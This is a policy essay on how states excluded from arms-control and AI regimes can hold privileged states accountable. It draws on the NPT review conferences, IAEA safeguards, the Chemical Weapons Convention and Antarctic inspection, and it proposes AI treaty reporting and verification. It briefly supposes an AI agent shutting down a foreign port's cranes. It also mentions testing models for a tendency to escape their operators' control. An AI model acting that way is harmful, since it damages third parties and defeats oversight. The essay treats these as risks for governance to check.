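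Stewart treats these practices as separate remedies because different people can use them and they work differently. Members and funders dominate most accountability mechanisms, which generally leaves outsiders with legal review as their best hope. But a very wide range of people can read a published document or submit a comment. The effect is less direct and harder to predict, though Stewart thinks it can be powerful, especially when transparency, participation and reason-giving operate together. For example, the club's members could hold a hearing on a draft rule for AI agents and change nothing. If they have to publish the draft, take comments from port authorities and respond in writing, they can no longer claim that nobody mentioned ports.

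The strict definition gives a diplomat whose country is offered "accountability" two questions to ask: who may demand the account, and what happens if the answer is bad. But it leaves out peer and reputational pressure, the only kinds of outside pressure that Grant and Keohane found very powerful states consistently face. An excluded state might neglect these pressures because they don't meet the definition.

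### Critics who can check an institution's claims

Buchanan and Keohane approach the problem through legitimacy, which they define as an institution's right to rule rather than a widespread belief that it has that right. They argue that state consent is not enough, partly because many governments violate their own citizens' rights and so have no legitimacy to pass on. They also don't require worldwide democracy, because no global public exists to exercise it.

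Under their own standard, an institution should have the continuing consent of democracies that respect rights. It should also not persist in violating basic human rights, should deliver benefits that nobody could get without it, and should live up to its own procedures and goals. It must give outsiders the information to judge whether it meets these conditions and to challenge the terms of its accountability, including who may hold it to account. These are matters of degree, and an institution that provides something vital might remain legitimate despite a serious failing.

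Excluded states gain most from the demand for information. If the club promises to treat all late accident reports alike, an outsider will struggle to find out whether it has been gentler with A than with a less favoured member. Buchanan and Keohane cite research by Randall Stone that found such favouritism at the International Monetary Fund, which relaxed its lending conditions in the 1990s for countries with rich and powerful patrons. But the outsider can easily find out whether the club's secretariat answers a request for the dates of all the reports. If an institution persistently refuses such requests, Buchanan and Keohane presume that it is illegitimate.

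Someone also has to check the answers that are given. Buchanan and Keohane rely on scattered campaign groups, experts and other critics, each of whom knows a little. After the port accident, an insurer might have a record of when the cranes stopped, a university might have logged the agent's network traffic, and a journalist might know when A called in its engineers. None of them could prove much alone. A's officials know more than any of them but cannot predict when someone will combine the evidence, so they have a reason to avoid conduct that they would have to hide. Buchanan and Keohane call this condition "productive uncertainty".

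Buchanan and Keohane have in mind fields such as human rights and the environment, which have many independent monitoring groups. Frontier AI has fewer, and an exclusive regime might reduce their number further by denying outsiders the machines and models they need for testing. Buchanan and Keohane also base their support for the idea on reasoning about incentives and give no case in which it restrained a powerful state.

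Their standard places a burden on outsiders too. If an institution meets the standard, outsiders have a moral reason to comply with its rules, or at least not to obstruct them, even when they dislike a particular rule. They should try to reform the institution instead of rejecting it outright. An excluded state that demands openness from the club should expect the club to ask for this in return.

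### Judging preventive force

Buchanan and Keohane had earlier applied the idea of accountability to war in *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), which concerns military action against a harm that is neither under way nor imminent. An AI club might consider such action if it believed an excluded state was building a secret data centre for a dangerous model.

Under their scheme, states that wanted to strike would first have to make a contract with a diverse group of other states. They would present their evidence to the Security Council and agree to let an impartial body judge them afterwards. After the strike, that body would examine whether their statements had been accurate and their force proportionate, and they could face sanctions if it found against them. States that had opposed the strike would also have to answer for what they had said and could face sanctions. If the Council blocked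 the strike, states that supported it could take the case to a coalition of democratic states with its own accountability procedures.

Putting the opponents at risk should discourage careless vetoes, but it could also deter a small country from contradicting a powerful one. The second route, through a coalition of democracies, has a similar weakness, because a club made up largely of democracies could be judged by its friends. The scheme also depends on someone being willing to punish a state as strong as A after a finding against it.

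*Governing the Preventive Use of Force* (2005), published in the same journal, criticises the proposal on moral grounds. A later article, *Grasping neither war nor peace* (2018), objects that the debate over such schemes has given little thought to conditions after the war, although many theorists hold that a war is proportionate only if it can secure a just peace. This makes a strike hard to judge soon afterwards. A panel that reported six months after a strike on a data centre could say whether the machines were there, but not yet whether the strike had started a longer conflict.

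### Objections to better procedure

An excluded state could obtain every procedure described so far and remain excluded. Kingsbury and colleagues find plausible the radical criticism that today's international institutions are "imperial" and serve the rich North at the expense of the South. If that criticism is correct, hearings and written reasons may help sustain an order that should end. Defenders answer that more accountable institutions could help excluded people gain power later. Kingsbury and colleagues think both sides are probably right in some way. But they concede that most of the proposals they knew of would mainly increase accountability to northern states, businesses and publics, and they suggest that effective participation for developing countries might be more urgent.

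The strength of this objection depends on what the outsider gives up. A government loses little by attending a hearing on chip exports if it states that it still claims equal rights. It makes a bad trade if it drops its claim to membership in exchange for an annual briefing, particularly if the briefings never lead the club to act differently.

The principles are also Western in origin. Kingsbury and colleagues acknowledge that their models of administrative law come from Europe and the United States, where they developed alongside the liberal state. They reply that a regime can follow its own rules and protect the rights of states without adopting a liberal philosophy. That seems right for a hearing before blacklisting, which any government could want for itself. Buchanan and Keohane's standard is more open to the objection, because it gives special standing to the consent of democracies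 that respect rights. If a club included China, one of its main members would have to accept a standard under which its own consent might count for nothing, and many excluded governments would have the same complaint. Such a club could agree more easily on the procedures than on the theory behind them.

Security officials will object that they cannot wait for comments or publish what they know. Kingsbury and colleagues note that national law commonly sets lower standards of accountability for national security, but they want careful thought before anyone copies those exceptions into international bodies. Openness can also do harm in ordinary diplomacy. Buchanan and Keohane cite David Stasavage's argument that public bargaining encourages negotiators to posture and makes talks more likely to break down. They still favour a strong presumption of openness that good reasons can overturn. They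 argue that the public can correct the ill effects of too much openness through further discussion, but has no democratic response to secret action by officials who are not accountable to it.

The need for speed and the need for secrecy justify different exceptions. In an emergency the club may have to skip the hearing beforehand, but it can still explain itself afterwards, though an explanation helps little if the damage is irreparable. It may need to keep the details of a software flaw secret, but that doesn't justify hiding the date of an accident. Even the scheme for preventive war would require states to show evidence before they attack.

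A club member may also ask why it should explain itself to a government that refuses inspections, shelters hackers or runs an undeclared data centre. The objection is fair when outsiders want a share of the benefits, because a state that won't report its own accidents has a poor claim to read other states' reports. It is much weaker when the club wants to impose a penalty. The Financial Action Task Force hears governments before listing them, and those governments have the most to lose if it is wrong. The people of an excluded country may also have had no part in their government's refusal, so the club could reasonably stop sending confidential briefings to a government that leaks them and still warn that country's hospitals about a security flaw in their software.

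## Public reporting and review conferences under the nuclear treaty

For about fifty years, governments without nuclear weapons have used the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) to press the five states it recognizes as nuclear-weapon states to account for their conduct. Unlike the port's government in the invented AI case, these excluded states can cite a promise. In Article VI, all 191 parties undertake to negotiate in good faith on disarmament and an end to the nuclear arms race, though the obligation falls mainly on the five.

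The treaty sets no deadline for disarmament and does not name anyone to whom the five nuclear-weapon states must report. Hartwell and Spilman (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability at the 2026 NPT Review Conference*, note that the treaty has no explicit mechanism for measuring whether parties carry it out. The parties have tried to build one through decisions at their conferences. Hartwell and Spilman work for the think tank BASIC. The government of Britain, one of the five, paid for their study.

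### How a review cycle works

A review cycle normally lasts five years. In each of the three years before the review conference, a preparatory committee open to all parties meets to debate how well states have carried out the treaty and to try to agree on recommendations. The next sessions will be in Vienna in 2028, Geneva in 2029 and New York in 2030, and the conference will be in New York in 2031. Each of the five nuclear-weapon states usually submits one public national report to the other parties per cycle, shortly before the conference.

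The conference lasts about four weeks. The first of its three main committees handles disarmament, the second handles safeguards and regional issues, and the third handles peaceful uses and everything else. Meanwhile, the president of the conference drafts a final document, which the parties try to adopt by consensus. The president asks whether he may take it that the conference wishes to adopt a text and, if no one objects, announces "It is so decided". The United Nations transcript *(16th meeting) Review Conference of the Parties* (2026) records delegates approving the dates of the next cycle and most of a procedural report this way in a 12-minute meeting, though a single objection would have stopped any of these decisions.

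### The bargains of 1995, 2000 and 2010

The NPT was due to run for 25 years, so in 1995 its parties had to decide whether to extend it. Many excluded states resisted a permanent extension without firmer assurances on disarmament. They accepted it as part of a package that included a set of disarmament principles, a resolution on the Middle East and a stronger review process. Diplomats described the bargain as "permanence with accountability". The five nuclear-weapon states got the permanent extension immediately, but their accountability depended on what they would agree to at later conferences.

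The 2000 review conference adopted thirteen practical steps towards disarmament, including more openness from the five nuclear-weapon states about their weapons and regular reports from all parties on Article VI. The first step was the early entry into force of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans nuclear test explosions. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, counts nine states that must still ratify it before it can take effect, including China, Russia and the United States. Reporting on Article VI increased in 2004 and 2005, but the 2005 conference ended without agreement and fewer states reported afterwards.

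The 2010 conference tried again with a 64-point action plan. It asked all parties for regular reports and encouraged the five nuclear-weapon states to agree on a standard form and how often to report. The five produced a common framework in 2013, and all of them submitted reports the following year.

The next two conferences failed over matters other than reporting. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement because of a proposed conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. Because the parties adopt the final document as a whole, the proposals on reporting failed too. The 2022 draft would have had the five nuclear-weapon states develop a standard reporting form and present reports twice in each review cycle, and it set aside time for other states to discuss them.

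A working group considered the reporting proposals separately in 2023, which should have removed this problem, but China, Russia and Iran rejected its recommendations. The group has not met since.

### The 2026 conference

Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese ambassador who presided over the 2026 review conference, circulated a first draft unusually early to leave time for bargaining, but there still wasn't enough. *The Clock Ticks Down* (Elbahtimy, 2026) recounts how delegates spent two full sessions commenting on the preamble without finishing it. Viet responded by cutting the draft from 13 pages to eight.

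Two days before the conference ended, the draft still offered the excluded states a real gain. Each of the five nuclear-weapon states would have faced a session on its national report at review conferences, and the UN disarmament office would have collected other states' questions in advance. Elbahtimy (2026), in *One Day To Go*, called this the most concrete element in the draft. By midnight, the draft provided for the sessions only once, in the next review cycle. It no longer included the word "interactive", and the discussion would take place in a "private plenary". Nobody defined that term, but Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, thought it probably meant excluding civil society and international organisations.

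The five nuclear-weapon states were quarrelling bitterly about one another's arsenals, but Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that these states worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments. The comparison of drafts in the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* lists what was removed or weakened, including criticism of growing arsenals and passages on a successor to the last US–Russian arms treaty and on limits to producing bomb material. The final draft also dropped the principle that the 1995 bargain to extend the treaty indefinitely does not entitle the five to keep their weapons indefinitely.

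Excluded states did preserve language on nuclear testing. The United States tried to delete support for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) from the text, but a large majority of delegations kept it in. It helped that they were defending an existing commitment that some of the five nuclear-weapon states also publicly supported.

The most publicized dispute concerned Iran. The United States and Israel had attacked Iranian nuclear facilities that were under international safeguards, and Washington wanted the conference to condemn Iran's failure to comply with its obligations. The final draft contained a paragraph, still in brackets, stating that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". According to diplomats who spoke anonymously to Flatoff and Kimball, the American delegation insisted on keeping the reference to Iran. Iran refused to accept it and objected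 to the removal of earlier language condemning the attacks. On 22 May Viet announced that there was no agreement and did not put the document forward.

Accounts differ on who was to blame. Viet said that no state had blocked consensus, because he had never asked the conference to decide. The American delegate accused Iran of holding the other parties hostage and said his government would have joined the consensus. Iran's UN mission blamed "obstructionism by the United States and its allies" in a post (quoted in New Kerala, 2026). Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association in Washington, called the American insistence on the Iran wording a key reason for the failure. Elbahtimy, who was present, thought that other disputes could also have prevented agreement, and that many of the treaty's traditional supporters no longer much cared whether the draft passed.

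Either government could have saved the text by giving way on one paragraph, so neither can put the whole blame on the other. The five nuclear-weapon states had also removed most of what would have given excluded states a reason to defend it.

### Consensus as a shield

The American delegate then proposed taking the paragraphs on the review process, including the discussion of national reports, out of the failed document and adopting them as a separate decision. Japan supported him, Russia and China objected, and Viet concluded that there was no consensus. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) gives a slightly different account, in which Viet made the request and Iran also blocked it. This episode is better evidence about accountability than the quarrel over Iran because, in both accounts, states under review helped prevent even a private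 and temporary form of questioning.

The consensus rule gives Samoa the same veto as Russia, but it favors the five recognized nuclear-weapon states because they can accept failure more easily. If the parties agree on nothing, the five keep their weapons and face no new questions about them, while the states that want disarmament leave with nothing. The five can therefore use the threat of failure to weaken a draft, and the others have to decide how weak a text they will accept.

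The rule can also hide who objected. A president can force a decision on a text, which makes opponents object publicly. Viet chose not to, saying he wanted to remain neutral. This was reasonable for a mediator, but it spared the objectors public embarrassment, one of the few penalties weaker states can impose.

Replacing consensus with voting would remove the veto, at least formally. Under the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America and the Caribbean, two-thirds of the parties present can adopt an amendment. If NPT parties used such a rule to order annual hearings, the five nuclear-weapon states could stay away. Under consensus, a government finds it harder to disown a promise because it accepted it, and the five did produce the common reporting framework they had agreed to in 2010.

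The drafters of an AI treaty could still require consensus for new obligations but write the duty to report and answer questions into the treaty itself. A privileged state could then block a stronger reporting rule, but it could not make the existing rule lapse by objecting at the review conference every five years.

### What the five report

The 2013 framework gives the five a loose set of topics covering disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. Under each heading, a government decides how much to reveal. Reports in 2014 and 2015 differed so much in structure and detail that outsiders found them hard to compare. Hartwell and Spilman's survey of national reports, diplomatic statements and other disclosures shows how differently the five understand openness:

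| State | What it offers as evidence of openness | What it resists |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Stockpile totals, doctrine, military budgets, visits to nuclear laboratories | Disarmament benchmarks and timelines |
| United Kingdom | A stockpile ceiling published in 2010, parliamentary scrutiny, consultation on its draft report | Benchmarks and timelines that it calls arbitrary |
| France | A 2008 declaration on its arsenal, past reductions, public presentation of draft reports | Review in the disarmament committee alone |
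| Russia | Regular reports under the 2013 framework | Any expansion of that framework |
| China | A nuclear doctrine that it calls stable and predictable | A standardised form |

The largest omissions concern quantities. Many excluded states want each report to give the number, type and status of warheads and the amount of fissile material (the uranium or plutonium used in bombs) held for military use. Hartwell and Spilman find that even the three Western powers have reported less than this under the NPT. Doctrine is easier to include because a government can describe its intentions without giving figures that others could check.

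Russia and China argue that the same level of openness would affect states differently. A state with a small or vulnerable arsenal may depend on rivals not knowing where its weapons are, so China fears that a standard reporting form would favour some of the five nuclear-weapon states over others. This is a serious argument against publishing locations, but a much less persuasive one against publishing an annual total, which would not help rivals find the weapons.

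Russia and the United States have already shared far more with each other. Under New START, their arms treaty in force from 2011, they exchanged data, admitted inspectors and created a commission, due to meet at least twice a year, where either side could question the other. Each gave its main rival this information because it received the same in return, which shows that neither considered it too dangerous for any foreign government to see. Most excluded states have no comparable secrets to trade.

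The five nuclear-weapon states have also argued over who else should report. Russia and China want reports from countries that host American nuclear weapons or rely on American nuclear protection, while the United States rejects treating those countries as a special category. Whether they should report is a legitimate question, since they take part in nuclear policy, but the dispute also gives each side a reason to delay its own reports until the other side's allies submit theirs.

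All five nuclear-weapon states have expressed at least conditional support for discussing national reports. Excluded states mostly want this discussion in the disarmament committee, where the five would have to explain their arsenals. The five generally prefer the third committee, where the discussion would cover all parts of the treaty and every state's record.

### What outsiders' demands changed

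Demands for disarmament deadlines rank lowest on the constraint test. All five nuclear-weapon states reject them, though they explain why. Demands for reports rank higher. The five had no common reporting framework before 2010, and they created one within three years after the action plan encouraged them to. They had little reason to do so except the request, so the excluded states can probably claim credit for a change of procedure.

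Disclosures about arsenals are harder to attribute to the review process. It probably encouraged them, but the governments that made them were already inclined to openness. In 2010 the United States announced that it had held 5,113 warheads the previous September and published a history of its stockpile back to 1962. Britain revealed the same year that it had no more than 225. Both disclosures came in a review year, and excluded states had been asking for more openness since at least 2000. But Russia and China resisted the same demands. Britain published its figure in a general defence review, and a nuclear power may also disclose roughly what it has to deter rivals.

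By September 2020 the American stockpile had fallen to 3,750 warheads, about 27 per cent below the 2009 figure. This decline is hard to credit to Article VI, because Washington and Moscow had negotiated their main limits directly with each other. START, which required reductions on both sides, entered into force in 1994, a year before the NPT parties strengthened their review process. France also made large cuts in the 1990s, but the end of the Cold War had given it its own reasons to do so. When New START expired in February 2026, no limits replaced it, even though the promises of 1995, 2000 and 2010 still stood.

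Recent conduct is also evidence against a strong effect. WILPF's *NPT News in Review* (2026), a publication by anti-nuclear campaigners, records that France told the 2026 conference it fully complied with its disarmament obligations and also mentioned an "upward adjustment" to its arsenal. China is building up its forces too. The review process may have prevented something worse, such as a return to nuclear testing, but there is no good way to establish this. Its clearest achievements are in the content and timing of the reports that the five nuclear-weapon states submit.

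### Exit and rival treaties

One reply is that the real sanction was always the threat that excluded states would leave the treaty or make a new one without the five nuclear-weapon states, rather than anything that happened at conferences. Iran's mission warned after the 2026 conference that the NPT had no future without disarmament. A mass withdrawal would hurt the five, who would lose the promises that keep most other countries from building nuclear weapons.

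But a country that left the treaty would be the first to suffer. It could lose nuclear supplies from members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, alarm its neighbours and perhaps encourage them to arm. It might also invite attack, a risk that Iran has faced even as a party. A threat to leave is most believable from a government that wants nuclear weapons, and other states would be unlikely to see its departure as a protest for disarmament. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states kept their arsenals after North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and went on to test nuclear weapons.

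The treaty's expiry date was a better source of leverage than the threat of leaving. In 1995 the five nuclear-weapon states needed the other parties to agree to an extension, so those parties could put pressure on them without leaving or breaking a promise. The excluded states traded this leverage for a review process that could not compel anyone. An AI treaty could instead run for ten years, with renewal depending on whether the privileged states had filed their reports and answered questions. The threat not to renew would still be limited, because excluded states would suffer too if the treaty lapsed and more countries raced to build dangerous systems.

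More than a hundred states adopted the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons without the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT. The treaty bans nuclear weapons for all its members, who can use its meetings to make demands that would never stay in an NPT draft. Austria, for example, has used them to call for independent analysis of how nuclear-armed states are modernising their arsenals and for clearer information about their targets.

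The prohibition treaty imposes a reputational sanction on the five nuclear-weapon states by making it harder for them to claim that the world accepts their arsenals. But none of them has joined, and nothing in their conduct since 2017 suggests that the treaty has led them to disarm. A rival AI treaty could have more effect if its members also agreed not to buy from companies in states that refused to report, an economic penalty that the prohibition treaty lacks.

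### A one-page AI report

The NPT record suggests that the report should be modest and its entries precise. Hartwell and Spilman list ten items proposed for a standard nuclear report, including modernisation plans, weapons stored abroad, the role of nuclear weapons in military doctrine and measures against accidental use. Most have a counterpart in AI. The table below shows what state A, the privileged state whose agent shut down the port, might file for one year. The figures are invented.

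| Field | Common standard | State A's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier systems | All systems above an agreed capability threshold on 31 December | 6 in use, 2 in training |
| Large data centres | All sites above an agreed power capacity, at home or abroad | 9, including 1 abroad |
| Planned growth | Sites due to open within two years | 3 |
| Military role | Permitted uses and changes since the last report | Logistics and cyber defence; other uses withheld |
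| Serious accidents | All accidents that caused damage outside the operator's own systems, with dates | 4, of which 3 reported within three days and 1 on day 24 |
| Prevention | Each new safeguard and the date it took effect | Agents barred from port networks since 1 June |
| Systems withdrawn | All systems retired or restricted for safety reasons | 1 retired |
| Pledges to outsiders | Text of any promise not to use frontier AI against them | None |

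The middle column matters as much as the entries. If A counts a campus of four buildings as one data centre and state B counts each building separately, A would report nine sites and B 36 for the same number of buildings. The standard also needs a rule for secrets. A could withhold an entry, but would have to mark it as withheld so that nobody took it for a zero. It would also have to give a general reason and name the office that made the decision.

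To handle questions, the club could adapt one of three formats that the UN Institute for Disarmament Research proposed for the NPT in 2025. A would publish its page eight weeks before a meeting, and other states would send in questions four weeks before. The secretariat would group the questions by subject and pass them to A at least two weeks before the meeting. After an open session, it would publish the report, the questions and a factual summary. An AI treaty could usefully add a list of the questions A had not answered. In the institute's most demanding format, independent experts would write the report and A would reply to it. That would stop A from choosing what to emphasise, but would also give it more reason to refuse.

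The port's government would ask why notice came on day 24. A might reply that its engineers had needed three weeks to find the cause. The port's government could then point out that the rule requires notice of an accident within three days, even if the cause is unknown. If A merely repeated its explanation, the port's government would have obtained only an answer. If A told its companies to send a first notice before investigating, it would have changed a procedure, and the dates in the next report would show whether its conduct had changed too.

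Nuclear reports take months because many departments have to approve them. A single page of counts and dates should be quicker to produce, so A could file it every year instead of every five years. But A would still be reporting on itself, and if it chose to leave out a tenth data centre, readers could not tell from the report.

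## Independent inspection of the privileged states

If state A leaves a tenth data centre out of its annual report, the other states will probably learn of it only if someone who doesn't work for A inspects A's facilities. An exclusive regime can arrange such inspections in three ways, which differ in what an excluded state learns.

In the simplest design, inspectors visit only the restricted states, as in the NPT's compulsory inspections. An excluded state then learns a good deal about its neighbours, which may be its main worry, but nothing about A.

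Under mutual inspection, the privileged states check one another, as the United States and Russia did under New START. Outsiders don't usually see the findings, but they can watch how the inspecting governments behave. If state B keeps complying with the agreement after each inspection of its rival, state A, then B probably found nothing alarming. That inference fails when both states are breaking the same rule, or when A's breach hurts only third countries, since B may not care if A's agents keep shutting down other countries' ports.

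Excluded states can also take part in inspections through an international body in which they have votes and staff. They then no longer depend on A's rivals for information, but what they learn still depends on where the body may go and what it may publish.

### The five and their voluntary offers

During the NPT negotiations, industrial countries without nuclear weapons feared that inspections would raise their costs and expose their trade secrets while American competitors escaped both. The United States offered to accept the same inspections at its civil plants. An official American analysis, *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, calls this offer critical to winning over countries such as Germany and Japan. The other four nuclear-weapon states later made offers of their own.

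These offers are much narrower than what the treaty requires of other states. Safeguards are the inspections and accounting checks of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In the 182 states that had comprehensive agreements by May 2023, the agency must ensure that safeguards cover all nuclear material, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards agreements*. In the five nuclear-weapon states, safeguards cover only material in facilities that the agency has selected from those the government offered.

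In the American version, the government lists plants that have no direct national security significance, and it can add or remove plants as it sees fit. Once the IAEA picks one, the operator describes the plant's design and the flow of material through it, and the two sides negotiate how inspections will work. The agency normally announces each visit in advance. Its inspectors examine records, measure material and take samples. If the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the plant, an NRC employee accompanies them. The NRC's *IAEA Safeguards* adds that the government can shield anything it considers sensitive, though the operator must make a reasonable effort to provide the necessary data another way.

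The US list contains close to 300 facilities. The IAEA has selected about 20 of them since 1980 and now inspects one, a plutonium store at Savannah River in South Carolina. White-Horton and Lane count 209 inspections at 14 facilities between 1981 and 1990 in *IAEA Domestic Inspections in the US*. France had 17 facilities open to regular inspection in 2024. The agency chose three of them, and its inspectors made ten visits totalling 61 person-days.

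Hiroshima Prefecture (2026) lists ten facilities under safeguards across all five states in 2024. The equivalent list for 2019, from Hiroshima for Peace, had 11. India has 16 and Pakistan has ten, though neither joined the treaty.

Obstruction only partly explains the low numbers, because the IAEA left most of the American and French offers unused. An agency with a limited budget has little reason to check whether a country that already has thousands of warheads is diverting power-station fuel for weapons. The offers were also meant to address a commercial complaint, and the British nuclear regulator, ONR, still describes their purpose that way in its *Voluntary Offer Agreement*.

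Outsiders learn very little about weapons from IAEA inspections in the five recognized nuclear-weapon states. In its annual statement, the IAEA (2024) concluded that safeguarded material in these states had stayed in peaceful use or "had been withdrawn from safeguards as provided for in the agreements". The agreements therefore allow a government to take material out of safeguards, and the statement doesn't cover military stocks. The agency does not publish how many inspections it makes in each of the five states.

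The original American offer meets the constraint test's grade for conduct, because Washington accepted a burden that the treaty did not impose after objections from states whose signatures it needed. Those states won the concession before they joined. The non-aligned countries, most of them developing states, were still asking the five nuclear-weapon states to accept comprehensive safeguards in 2025, long after they had given up the leverage of withholding their signatures.

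### Bomb material and the Trilateral Initiative

In 1994 the United States began to open stores of surplus plutonium and highly enriched uranium to inspection. White-Horton and Lane count more than 600 inspections at five such sites by about 2017. At the Virginia site, contractors finished diluting 50 tonnes of the uranium in 2006. The timing of the opening suggests that Washington acted partly to win over states without nuclear weapons, whose votes it needed to extend the NPT in 1995, but it also had no further military use for the material.

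Much of the material from dismantled weapons posed a harder problem, because its shape or composition was secret and an ordinary measurement could reveal how to build a bomb. In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA started the Trilateral Initiative to address this. Shea, who headed the IAEA office responsible for it, describes the goal in *The Trilateral Initiative* as a system under which the two countries could submit classified material to international monitoring irrevocably and indefinitely.

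According to *The Trilateral Initiative* (2014), the three partners held 98 joint events over six years and made substantial progress on equipment and procedures. They also wrote a model agreement that either country could have signed with the agency. Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, concluded that the agency could verify even classified material without seeing the secrets in it.

Neither country ever put material under the model agreement. The 2000 NPT review conference called for the parties to complete and implement the Initiative, and in September 2001 the American and Russian ministers were still meeting the IAEA's director to review progress (IAEA 2001). The Initiative ended a year later. *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, published by the VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna, reports that new administrations in both countries had decided to end it on the ground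 that it had succeeded.

The Initiative was easy to drop because it never set an amount of material or a date. Leaving its model agreement unsigned broke no promise, whereas Russia had contracted to sell the United States 500 tonnes of weapons uranium, diluted for use as reactor fuel, and neither side could walk away without breaking that contract. The excluded states had asked for a working inspection system and got a finished design, which answered their request but did not change procedure. Shea and Rockwood argue that the agreement could still be used. An AI treaty that funds research on inspection should also name the sites that will open, and when, so that a new government cannot drop the inspections without breaching the treaty.

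### Chemical weapons under equal rules

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires every party to declare its chemical weapons, destroy them and admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and it has no privileged class of states. Russia declared nearly 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents and the United States nearly 28,000, together most of the world's declared stockpile.

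International inspectors were on site while the chemical weapons destruction plants ran. They checked the weapons against the declarations, followed them through the plant and confirmed that nobody had diverted any. The possessor state paid for both the inspections and the destruction. The inspectors reported to an organisation whose 41-member Executive Council has no permanent seats and no vetoes, so a country that had never owned a chemical weapon could question the Americans and Russians about theirs. Russia finished destroying its declared weapons in 2017 and the United States in 2023.

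Both missed the original deadline of 2007 and the extended one of 2012. The other parties could not make them go faster, but they attached conditions, including regular progress reports and visits by Council delegations to the destruction plants. When it became clear that the two would also miss the 2012 deadline, the parties voted for further reporting, with only Iran against.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, two military superpowers let an international body watch them destroy an entire class of weapons. This is the best result inspection has produced for outsiders. The treaty deserves more credit for the inspection than for the destruction, which also had other causes. In 1985 the US Congress had ordered the army to destroy most of its stockpile, in 1990 Washington and Moscow had agreed on large cuts, and foreign governments helped pay for Russia's destruction plants.

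Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention could only confirm what Russia had declared. In March 2018, less than six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile, someone used a Novichok nerve agent against a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. A party that suspects another of hiding stocks can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on that party's territory, and only a three-quarters vote of the Executive Council within 12 hours can stop it. No party demanded one in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because a government that demands an inspection and finds nothing looks foolish and may face one itself. The American law that implements the convention lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

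Russia did face a consequence elsewhere. In 2023 it failed to win re-election to the Executive Council, where it had sat since the convention began. It could not lose its UN Security Council seat this way, because that seat is permanent.

### Open doors in Antarctica

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 reserves the continent for peaceful purposes, and Article VII lets certain parties check compliance themselves. They appoint their own nationals as observers, who may enter any station at any time and inspect ships and aircraft at the points where they load or unload. American observers visited Soviet stations in 1964, when the Soviet government still refused on-site inspection at home.

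Only the Antarctic Treaty's 29 consultative parties, about half of its members, have the right to inspect. These states therefore inspect one another, but two features of the system help outsiders. First, a member can earn consultative status through substantial research, as India did in 1983 after sending expeditions. Second, under Article 14 of the treaty's 1991 environmental protocol, the inspected state may comment on the report, which then goes to all parties and becomes public after they have discussed it.

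The superpowers' acceptance of these visits counts as a change of conduct, but the consultative parties wrote the inspection rule themselves, and outsiders didn't force it on them. When Malaysia and other developing countries attacked the arrangement at the UN in the 1980s, the consultative parties let the treaty's other members attend their meetings but did not give them the right to inspect.

Antarctica was also easy to open to inspection, since neither superpower had important forces there. Powerful states have mostly let international inspectors see things they were giving up or could show at little risk, such as obsolete chemical shells, surplus plutonium and civil power plants. New START inspectors saw missiles that were ready for use, but those inspectors came from the one country that offered the same access in return. Frontier data centres are the asset A most wants to keep using,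 so A will resist outside inspectors much harder than the chemical weapons record might suggest.

### How an AI inspection could work

Inspectors would begin with A's declaration of its data centres and the number of AI chips in each. They would visit the sites, count the chips and install cameras so that none could be removed unnoticed. They would also need the chip makers' sales records. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that tracking chips from the factory will work better than searching for secret buildings, because few companies make the chips. If the makers had sold A 900,000 chips and inspectors found 800,000, A would have to account for the other 100,000, and this would probably reveal the tenth data centre.

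Inspectors must next find out how much the chips are being used. A site with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. Suppose the inspectors can confirm that 68 million went to permitted work, and that the treaty forbids training runs above 10 million. The 4 million unexplained hours are too few for a forbidden run, but three such sites would have 12 million between them. A company can spread one training run over several sites, so inspectors must add up the unexplained hours for the whole country. Power meters help because chips that A calls idle should not be drawing full power, but the meters are much worse at showing what kind of work a busy chip is doing.

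To confirm the 68 million hours, inspectors would check A's records of its large training runs. A would store snapshots of each model as it trained, along with the code and data. The inspectors would pick a few stretches of training at random, rerun them on separate machines and check whether the results matched A's snapshots. A won't hand its code and data to a foreign laboratory, so the reruns have to take place in a small data centre that both sides have secured.

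Outside evaluators would then test the finished models for dangers such as helping with biological weapons or tending to escape their operators' control. They need proof that they are testing the model A uses, because A could submit a safer one. Some AI chips can already run a program in a sealed area of memory and certify which program it was, which would let evaluators check that the submitted model matches the one in use without taking a copy.

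None of these checks would catch work on chips that nobody has counted. To detect such work, the regime needs engineers who can report a breach safely, confidential interviews with staff, and the members' intelligence agencies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite images, which private groups can also buy, only as a supplement.

| Check | Readiness | Main obstacle |
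|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site | Possible now | States must grant access |
| Staff interviews and whistleblower schemes | Possible now | Loyal or frightened staff may stay silent |
| Power meters and devices that read traffic between chips | Needs development | A state could disguise one kind of work as another |
| Re-running parts of a training run | Needs development | No data centre that rivals both trust |
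| Certified tests of the deployed model | Simple versions soon | A state could probably break today's chip security |

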